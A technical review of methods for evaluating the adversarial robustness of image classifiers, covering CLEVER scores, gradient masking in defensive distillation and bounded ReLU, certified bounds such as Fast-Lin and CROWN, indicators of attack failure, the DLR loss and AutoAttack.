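The second version of the theorem applies to networks with smooth activations such as tanh or the sigmoid. Let γ be the margin at the image and b the norm of its gradient there. Let a be the largest norm, anywhere in the ball, of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the gradient itself changes. After a change δ, the margin is at least

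$$\gamma - b\,\|\delta\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\|\delta\|^2$$

so the network's answer can't change to the target class as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2a\gamma}}{a}$$

and δ stays inside the ball. The program computes γ and b directly at the image. Only a needs sampling and extreme value theory.

This can make the score less sensitive to sampling errors. Suppose γ = 3, b = 1.5 and a = 1, which gives a bound of 1.37. If sampling found only half the true value of a, the bound would rise to 1.58, which is 15% too high. Finding only half the true Lipschitz constant doubles the original score. The advantage shrinks when the curvature term dominates.

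Weng and colleagues computed the original CLEVER score and its second-order version on a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR-10. For the least likely target class, the mean L2 scores were 0.057 for the original and 0.051 for the second-order version, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a mean distortion of 0.310. For random targets, the figures were 0.049, 0.036 and 0.264. The attack distortion was thus five to seven times as large as the scores for these two kinds of target. Neither score was consistently tighter. The second-order score was higher on 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but on only 24% when it was random.

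None of this solves the staircase problem. If a function is flat at every sampled point, its gradient and curvature there are zero, so the second-order score would also rise to its cap.

### A stand-in for the missing gradient

For the staircase itself, Weng and colleagues borrowed a technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had developed for attacking defended networks, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It relies on the fact that a defence of this kind barely alters the image, so h(x) is close to x. The program rounds the image as usual when it computes the network's output. When it computes the gradient, it treats the rounding as if it did nothing:

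$$\nabla_x f(h(x)) \approx \nabla_{\hat x} f(\hat x)\big|_{\hat x = h(x)}$$

In this formula f is the undefended network. The zeros disappear, and CLEVER sees the undefended network's gradients at the rounded points.

They tested this on a DenseNet, a 121-layer ImageNet network, with two transformations that have no useful gradient. One cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression at 75% quality. The table gives the mean L2 scores for 100 randomly chosen images, leaving out any that the network misclassified:

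| Target class | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19% to 28%, so neither made the network look more robust. Weng and colleagues took this as confirmation that such transformations add no real robustness. They didn't report the transformed networks' scores without BPDA, so the experiment doesn't show how large the error would have been.

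The corrected score isn't a guaranteed lower bound for the network with its transformation, even if the estimated Lipschitz constant is exact. The theorem applies to the undefended network, and rounding can enlarge a change before it reaches that network. Cutting a colour value to 3 bits sets its last 5 bits to zero, so 31 becomes 0 while 32 stays 32. If an attacker finds 100 values of 31 in an image and raises each by one, the L2 size of the change is 0.04, but the network's input changes by 1.25. An ImageNet image contains about 150,000 values, so an attacker has plenty next to a threshold to choose from.

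BPDA therefore fixes the failure that Goodfellow described, but only if the evaluator knows which step destroys the gradients and has a good substitute for it. Goodfellow had conceded this, but his point about silent failures still holds because gradient masking can be accidental, as it was in defensive distillation.

### Logits or probabilities

The output CLEVER uses determines whether distillation's large logits can distort the score. If it uses the logits, their enlargement has no effect, because the margin and the slope grow by the same factor. For example, a linear network with two classes, 784 pixels, a margin of 3 and a slope of 2.4 scores 3/2.4 = 1.25, which is also its minimum distortion. With logits 40 times larger, it still scores 120/96 = 1.25.

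If CLEVER used the softmax probabilities, the original network would score a little under 1. In the enlarged network, the difference between the two probabilities is almost 1 at the image and is steep only near the boundary between the classes, which random points almost never reach. In 784 dimensions, a random step of length 5 typically moves only 5/√784, or 0.18, along the steepest direction, which changes the lead of 120 by about 17. Even the most extreme of 512,000 points would probably leave a lead of more than 30.

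With a lead that large, the softmax shrinks the gradient to less than a billionth. The score would reach its cap of 5, four times the true minimum distortion, even though the decision boundary had not moved.

Weng and colleagues replied that they always use the logits, and their released code is consistent with this. The program that collects the gradients, *estimate_gradient_norm.py* (Weng and Zhang, 2017), has a fixed setting that selects the logits, with a comment that logit gradients are "usually larger and more stable". The program also loads distilled networks from files whose names end in "distilled-100", which suggests a distillation temperature of 100.

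The enlarged logits alone therefore don't explain why the distilled networks scored higher. Their decision boundaries may have moved, their steepest slopes may have come closer to the slope an attacker can use, or the sampling error may have differed between the networks.

### Steep regions that random points miss

Sampling can fail even when every gradient is correct and the function is smooth. Suppose that the margin around an MNIST image changes slowly everywhere except in one ball of radius 0.5, centred at distance 1 from the image. An attacker who enters that ball can quickly change the network's answer, but the probability that a random direction from the image points into it is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. Extreme value theory can't correct for this, because it extrapolates from the gradients that CLEVER has sampled, which carry no information about a region where the gradients behave differently.

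*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* groups CLEVER with methods whose results hold with a certain probability. But CLEVER doesn't provide a probability that its score is correct, and the example shows why calculating one would be hard without further assumptions about the network.

The released code improves on the sampling described in the paper by placing more points close to the image. For the L2 norm, it spreads the points roughly evenly over distances from 0 to 3 instead of filling a ball of radius 5 uniformly. About half of them are within 1.5 of the image, where the uniform method would place practically none. The code also clips each point to the valid range of pixel values, which moves many of them even closer. The directions remain random, so the samples would still miss the small steep ball.

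Other details of the code can raise the score. The paper's method caps each score at the radius of the ball, but the scoring program, *clever.py* (Weng and Zhang, 2017), does not. For the L-infinity norm, the gradient program samples only within 0.1 of the image. In that norm, the MNIST network with bounded ReLU had a published mean score of 0.257 for the least likely target. If the published figures came from these settings, the theorem would support a score of at most 0.1 for any image.

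*clever.py* fits the reverse Weibull distribution from seven starting values and keeps the fit that does best in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, so a high pass rate in that test is weaker evidence of a good fit. When even the best fit is very poor, the program prints a message and uses the largest sampled gradient instead, so the score is either correct or too high. Weng and Zhang kept changing the repository after publication, so the published tables may have been produced with different settings.

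### The capped network's impossible scores

The capped MNIST network provides direct evidence that CLEVER can underestimate how steeply the margin falls. Suppose an image has a margin of m, and its CLEVER score and attack distortion equal the averages for the least likely target class, 3.312 and 2.349. CLEVER estimated that the margin falls at a rate of at most m/3.312. But the attack reduced the margin from m to zero over a distance of 2.349, so the slope somewhere on the straight line to the adversarial example was at least m/2.349, which is 41% steeper than the estimate.

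Bounded ReLU could cause this error by shrinking the gradients at points far from the image. For example, a neuron with a cap of 1 might receive an input of 0.9 for the original image, and random noise might shift this input with a standard deviation of 0.5. An ordinary ReLU would then have a slope of 1 for 96% of the noisy images. The capped version would have that slope for only 54%, because the noise often pushes the input past the cap. If a path through the network contains four such neurons that vary independently, all four pass on the gradient for 86% of the noisy images with ordinary ReLU and 9% with the cap.

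This can't be the whole explanation if the sampling followed the released code, because many of the sampled points are close to the image and CLEVER keeps only the largest gradients. Many neurons may also already be at the cap for the original image, because its white strokes produce strong signals. A deliberate change could bring many of them below the cap together, making the margin steeper as the change grows, while random changes would push some neurons down and others up.

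Both explanations are conjectures. One could test them by counting the neurons at the cap along the attack's path and at the random points, or by repeating the calculation in smaller balls. The true local Lipschitz constant can't increase when the ball shrinks, so a drop in a score that is below its cap would indicate a sampling error.

### How accurate sampled constants are

The capped network could be an exception, and only a comparison with exact values can show how common such errors are. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) made this comparison in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*. They expressed the network and its gradient as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take only whole values. Here, those variables represent whether each ReLU is on or off. A standard solver then finds the exact steepest slope in the region. Solving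 time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so they used small networks.

One set of networks had three hidden layers of 20 neurons and distinguished the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST, within an L-infinity distance of 0.1. The other had ten inputs and learned an artificial dataset. The table shows how far each estimate of the Lipschitz constant was from the exact value:

| Method | MNIST, 1 or 7 | Artificial data |
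|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | −37% | +28% |

On MNIST, the correction from extreme value theory made up only about an eighth of the shortfall in the estimated Lipschitz constant. An estimate 37% too low makes the score 59% too high. On the artificial data, the correction overshot, and an estimate 28% too high makes the score 22% too low. Jordan and Dimakis also found that the estimation methods' errors grew as a network trained, so a method that works on an untrained network may do worse on a trained one.

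These errors are much larger than the average of about 1% that *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* reported. The number of inputs may explain much of the difference. That framework's validated method searches a region by halving it along every input dimension, which turns one box into 2ⁿ boxes for n inputs. A thorough search is practical only when n is small, which is also when random points cover a region well. Both searching and sampling are much harder for an image with 784 pixels.

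An error of 59% would affect the comparison of defences if it differed between networks. On MNIST, the untargeted score rose by only 20% with distillation and 16% with bounded ReLU. Jordan and Dimakis tested neither defence, and their networks were far smaller than those of Weng and colleagues, so their figures can't be used to correct these scores. But their results show that sampling errors can be larger than the gains in CLEVER score on MNIST.

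A better sampling scheme could reduce these errors, but a fast method with a useful guarantee for every ReLU network is unlikely to exist. Jordan and Dimakis proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always approximate the Lipschitz constant to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. The result covers the L1 and L-infinity norms. It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good estimates for particular networks. CLEVER remains in use as one such estimate, and the July 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* lists it among the available methods.

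## Certified bounds and checks for failed attacks

On the MNIST network with bounded ReLU, the untargeted CLEVER score rose while the attack distortion fell, and these two results alone can't show which measure better reflects the network's robustness. A certified lower bound can replace the CLEVER estimate with a proven distance within which no adversarial example exists. Checks on the attack can show whether it failed because no adversarial example was nearby or because the search broke down.

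### Carrying limits through a network

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, presented a certified method called Fast-Lin in the same year as CLEVER. For each neuron, it computes limits l and u on the input y that the neuron can receive when the image changes by at most ε. If l is zero or more, ReLU passes the input on unchanged, and if u is zero or less, it returns zero. Only a neuron whose range extends to both sides of zero needs an approximation. Fast-Lin encloses its output between two parallel lines:

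$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,y \;\le\; \max(y,0) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l)$$

Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by δ, up to 0.1 in either direction, and a neuron receives y = 1 + 20δ. Then l = −1 and u = 3, so the neuron's output lies between 0.75y and 0.75y + 0.75. Suppose also that the predicted class leads its rival by

$$g = 3.5 - \max(y,0) + 10\,\delta$$

Taken separately, the neuron's output could be as high as 3 and the last term as low as −1. The margin could then be −0.5, which guarantees nothing. But the two extremes can't occur together, because the neuron reaches 3 only when δ is 0.1. Replacing the neuron with its upper line keeps track of this:

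$$g \;\ge\; 3.5 - \big(0.75\,(1+20\,\delta)+0.75\big) + 10\,\delta \;=\; 2 - 5\,\delta$$

The right-hand side is never below 1.5 for the permitted changes, so none of them can alter the network's answer.

The method works the same way for a full network. To bound the margin from below, Fast-Lin uses the upper line for neurons that reduce the margin and the lower line for those that increase it. This leaves a linear function of the pixels, and a simple formula gives its minimum over all changes of size ε. Applying the same substitution layer by layer gives l and u for each new layer. A binary search then finds the certified bound, which is the largest ε that keeps the lower limit on the margin positive.

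Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, extended this to any activation function that fits between two lines over its input range. Their method, CROWN, also allows the lines to have different slopes. Bounded ReLU meets the condition. If the input can fall below zero and also exceed the cut-off t, one valid pair of lines is

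$$\frac{t}{u}\,y \;\le\; f_t(y) \;\le\; \frac{t}{t-l}\,(y-l)$$

For the neuron above with a cap of 1, these are y/3 and (y + 1)/2. If the whole range lies above the cap, the output is t and needs no approximation.

Certification could therefore distinguish a neuron whose input barely exceeds the cap t from one whose input is far above it. Both have zero gradient, but only the second is certain to still output t after a moderate change to the image.

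Zhang and colleagues compared ReLU with tanh, the sigmoid and arctan, which have an upper limit like bounded ReLU, but they did not test bounded ReLU itself. On an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, the mean certified L2 bound was 0.508 with ReLU, 0.445 with the sigmoid, 0.303 with arctan and 0.273 with tanh. On CIFAR-10, tanh and arctan gave about half the ReLU bound. Limiting a neuron's output evidently doesn't guarantee a larger certified bound. The smaller bounds don't show that the tanh networks were less robust, because the lines used to calculate them may fit a curved function less closely.

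### How loose the bounds are

Weng and colleagues compared certified bounds, CLEVER scores and attacks on the same fully connected networks. For the two smallest, they also computed the exact minimum distortion with Reluplex, a verification program. The figures are mean L-infinity distances over 100 images with random target classes:

| Network | Fast-Lin | Exact minimum | CLEVER | Carlini-Wagner |
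|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 | 0.031 | 0.078 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.039 | 0.081 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.031 | – | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.008 | – | 0.079 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | – | 0.011 | 0.022 |

The attack came closest to the true minimum distortion on the two networks where it is known. Its distortion was 4% too high on one network and 19% too high on the other, while CLEVER gave a little over half of the true minimum. Both networks are tiny and undefended, so these results can't show how either method behaves on a defended network, but they show that a good attack can come very close to the minimum.

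Exact verification could resolve any conflicting results from a score and an attack, but it quickly becomes impractical. Reluplex took 38 seconds per image on the two-layer network and 11.6 hours on the three-layer one. Fast-Lin took about 6 milliseconds on the three-layer network.

Fast-Lin's bounds are fast to compute, but they loosen with depth. The attack distortion was 2.6 times the certified bound on the smallest network and 16 times on the CIFAR-10 one. Every neuron that Fast-Lin encloses between lines adds some slack, 0.75 in the example above. The slack widens the input ranges of the next layer, so more of its neurons have ranges that span zero and must also be enclosed between lines. CROWN reduces the slack by choosing a better lower line for each neuron. This improved the certified bounds by up to 26%, but on the CIFAR-10 network the attack distortion was still 13 times the bound.

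Probably no fast method can remove this problem for every network. Weng and colleagues proved that, if a standard assumption in complexity theory holds, no efficient algorithm can always approximate the minimum L1 distortion to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

Fast-Lip is a certified counterpart to CLEVER. Like CLEVER, it divides the margin by a Lipschitz constant, but it computes a proven upper limit on the constant instead of sampling gradients. For each entry of the gradient, it takes the worst case over the uncertain neurons, which could be on or off. Suppose a neuron that is always on contributes 2 to an entry, while two uncertain neurons contribute 1.5 and −0.5 when they are on. The entry then lies between 1.5 and 3.5, and Fast-Lip uses 3.5.

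The worst combination for one pixel may be incompatible with the worst for another, so the method can greatly overestimate the slope. On the four-layer MNIST network, Fast-Lip certified 0.0026 and CLEVER gave 0.079, 30 times as much. The formula's correct value is at least 0.0026, but that bound is too far below CLEVER's estimate to show whether the estimate is too high.

### Certified bounds on defended networks

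Weng and colleagues also applied Fast-Lin to MNIST networks with defensive distillation at T = 100 and to others with adversarial training. The adversarial training used ten PGD steps and changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The table gives the mean certified L-infinity bounds:

| Network | Target class | Undefended | Distilled | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 1,024 | Runner-up | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.147 |
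| | Random | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.173 |
| | Least likely | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.201 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 | Runner-up | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| | Random | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.112 |
| | Least likely | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

Distillation raised the bound by between 49% and 164%. Adversarial training multiplied it by between 8 and 14.

A distilled network's larger logits can't produce this increase on their own. Multiplying all the logits by 100 also multiplies the bounds on the margin by 100, so they still reach zero at the same ε. Either the minimum distortion rose, or distillation made the network easier to certify.

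For random targets, the undefended four-layer network's certified bound was 37% of the undefended three-layer network's, yet attacks needed changes of similar size (0.130 and 0.148). A difference in looseness alone can therefore more than double a certified bound, which is about as much as distillation raised it.

The evidence for adversarial training is much stronger. The attack fooled the undefended three-layer network with a mean change of 0.148 for random targets, so the mean minimum distortion was at most that. With adversarial training, it was at least 0.173. This proves that the average increased on these images, provided that the two comparisons these figures come from used the same undefended network. The network's certified bounds are nearly identical in both, which suggests that it was the same one.

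The distilled network's bound of 0.038 is about a quarter of the 0.148 it would have to exceed for the same proof, so distillation could have increased robustness, left it unchanged or reduced it. These networks also have no convolutional layers, so their bounds can't show whether the CLEVER scores of the distilled convolutional networks were correct.

### Signs that an attack has failed

Without a tight certified bound, an evaluator has to judge whether the attack was working. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that claimed to resist attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to attacks. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. They listed five signs of this problem:

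1. A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds on fewer than 100% of images.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
5. Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

Each check looks for a result that a working attack should never produce. For example, an attacker who can change an image without limit could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, so an unlimited attack that fails must have a fault.

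Defensive distillation shows at least one of these signs in published results. FGSM failed when Papernot and colleagues ran it directly on distilled MNIST networks, but succeeded when they used an undistilled substitute to craft the adversarial examples. An attack with no limit on perturbation size would have exposed the problem without a second network. The original JSMA test stopped after altering 112 features, but raising that limit would not have helped an attack whose gradients were all zero.

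Two of the signs would probably not have revealed the problem. The single-step FGSM and the iterative JSMA both failed, so comparing them would have shown little. Random sampling seldom finds adversarial examples in hundreds of dimensions, even on an undefended network.

For bounded ReLU, the published results suggest a weak attack more than gradient masking. FGSM with an unlimited step left more than half of the MNIST images correctly classified, both with and without the defence. Direct attacks on the capped convolutional network also did more damage than transferred ones, as expected when gradients are useful.

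Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such warnings into six automatic tests:

| Indicator | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within 0.001 of the image |
| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later image that fails |
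| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools the substitute network but not the target |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change |

Pintor and colleagues applied the tests to defensive distillation. The original attack left the distilled network 95% accurate on 100 images, and two indicators fired, one for unavailable gradients and one for unconstrained attack failure. The second fired on all ten images checked. When the attack used the logits instead of the softmax, accuracy fell to 1%.

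The limit on the change for MNIST networks was 0.5, which allows an even simpler check. In the L-infinity norm, a change of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier assigns that grey image only one label, so it can resist such an attack on at most one class of digits, roughly a tenth of the test set. If the distilled network was tested at this limit, an accuracy of 95% under attack could only mean that the attack had missed adversarial images that exist.

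The tests also flagged k-winners-take-all. Its predictions were unstable, some attacks discarded adversarial examples they had already found, and some stopped too early. Its accuracy under attack fell from 67% to 9% when the attack averaged the gradient over 2,000 noisy copies of each image, ran for more steps and returned the best result.

No indicator flagged a problem when PGD was run on an ordinary network, which fell to 0% accuracy, or on an adversarially trained one, which kept 48%. Pintor and colleagues didn't test bounded ReLU. The unconstrained attack test would have flagged its original evaluation, but the test for incomplete optimisation would have been little use because FGSM takes only one step.

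Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation can trigger no indicator and still miss a stronger attack. The test for unconstrained attack failure flagged all six recently published robust models that they examined, and they called those evaluations unreliable. But the warning doesn't show that the reported accuracies were too high, because an attack that gets stuck far from an image can still search effectively within 8/255 of it.

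### A loss that ignores the size of the logits

Distillation defeated attacks that used the cross-entropy loss because the softmax rounded the gradients to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the same failure in a published CIFAR-10 model. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero in finite arithmetic, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant didn't change the model's predictions but made PGD much more successful.

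The Carlini-Wagner loss avoids the softmax but still grows with the logits, so an attack that uses it needs a suitable constant. Carlini and Wagner's own attack searches for this constant, the weight c. Croce and Hein noted that, in principle, an extreme rescaling could still mask the gradients of an attack that uses this loss.

Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). With z for the logits and y for the correct class, it is

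$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k\neq y} z_k - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The attack tries to make this loss as large as possible, and the loss is positive only when the network's answer is wrong.

With logits of 4, 2 and 0 and the first class correct, the loss is (2 − 4)/(4 − 0) = −0.5. If a defence multiplies the logits by 100, the loss is (200 − 400)/(400 − 0), still −0.5. The same is true for every image, so the gradient is also unchanged. The formula contains no exponentials that could round to zero. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the constant cancels in both subtractions.

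The denominator includes the third-largest logit because if it used the two largest instead, the loss would equal −1 for every correctly classified image, and its gradient would be zero.

Pintor and colleagues report results for a distilled network attacked with APGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Changing only the attack's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the network's accuracy under attack from 99% to 0%.

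DLR can also fail. Deep Neural Rejection, a defence that adds a class for suspicious inputs, can make all its scores nearly equal, so DLR's denominator becomes extremely small. APGD reduced that defence's accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy but only to 20% with DLR.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of APGD, one using cross-entropy and the other a targeted form of DLR that tries nine wrong classes. The others are FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which is also a white-box attack, and Square Attack, which needs only the network's outputs. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

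Bounded ReLU should pose no special difficulty for AutoAttack. This is an inference from the success of Carlini and Wagner's unmodified attack, which also relies on differences between logits.

### Shared tests and tools

Standard attack suites have made it harder to report robustness from one weak attack. Pintor and colleagues describe RobustBench as a public benchmark that accepts robust models and tests them with AutoAttack. It also flags an evaluation if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy more than the gradient-based attacks do, one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues listed. Pintor and colleagues caution that the flag can miss faulty evaluations because adversarial examples are harder to find without gradients. AutoAttack itself warns about randomness and zero gradients.

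AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which credits its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. But fixed settings mean nobody has adapted the attack to the defence under test.

Language models may eventually do some of that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well they can write attacks on published image defences without human help, scoring each attempt by the attack's success rate. The paper described the task as hard but not intractable for the models of early 2025. A failed attempt would still not show whether the defence was robust or the model had missed an attack that works.

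The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library of defences, attacks and metrics. Its authors include Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat, who proposed combining bounded ReLU with Gaussian data augmentation as a defence. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* lists Gaussian data augmentation and label smoothing among the library's defences, but not bounded ReLU or defensive distillation.

Three of the four metrics in that version apply to neural networks: empirical robustness, loss sensitivity and CLEVER. Gradient masking can distort all three because each depends on an attack or on gradients. The fourth verifies robustness, but only for ensembles of decision trees. Pintor and colleagues found that the library's PGD attack could return its last image even when it had found an adversarial example earlier, which would make a network look more robust than it was.
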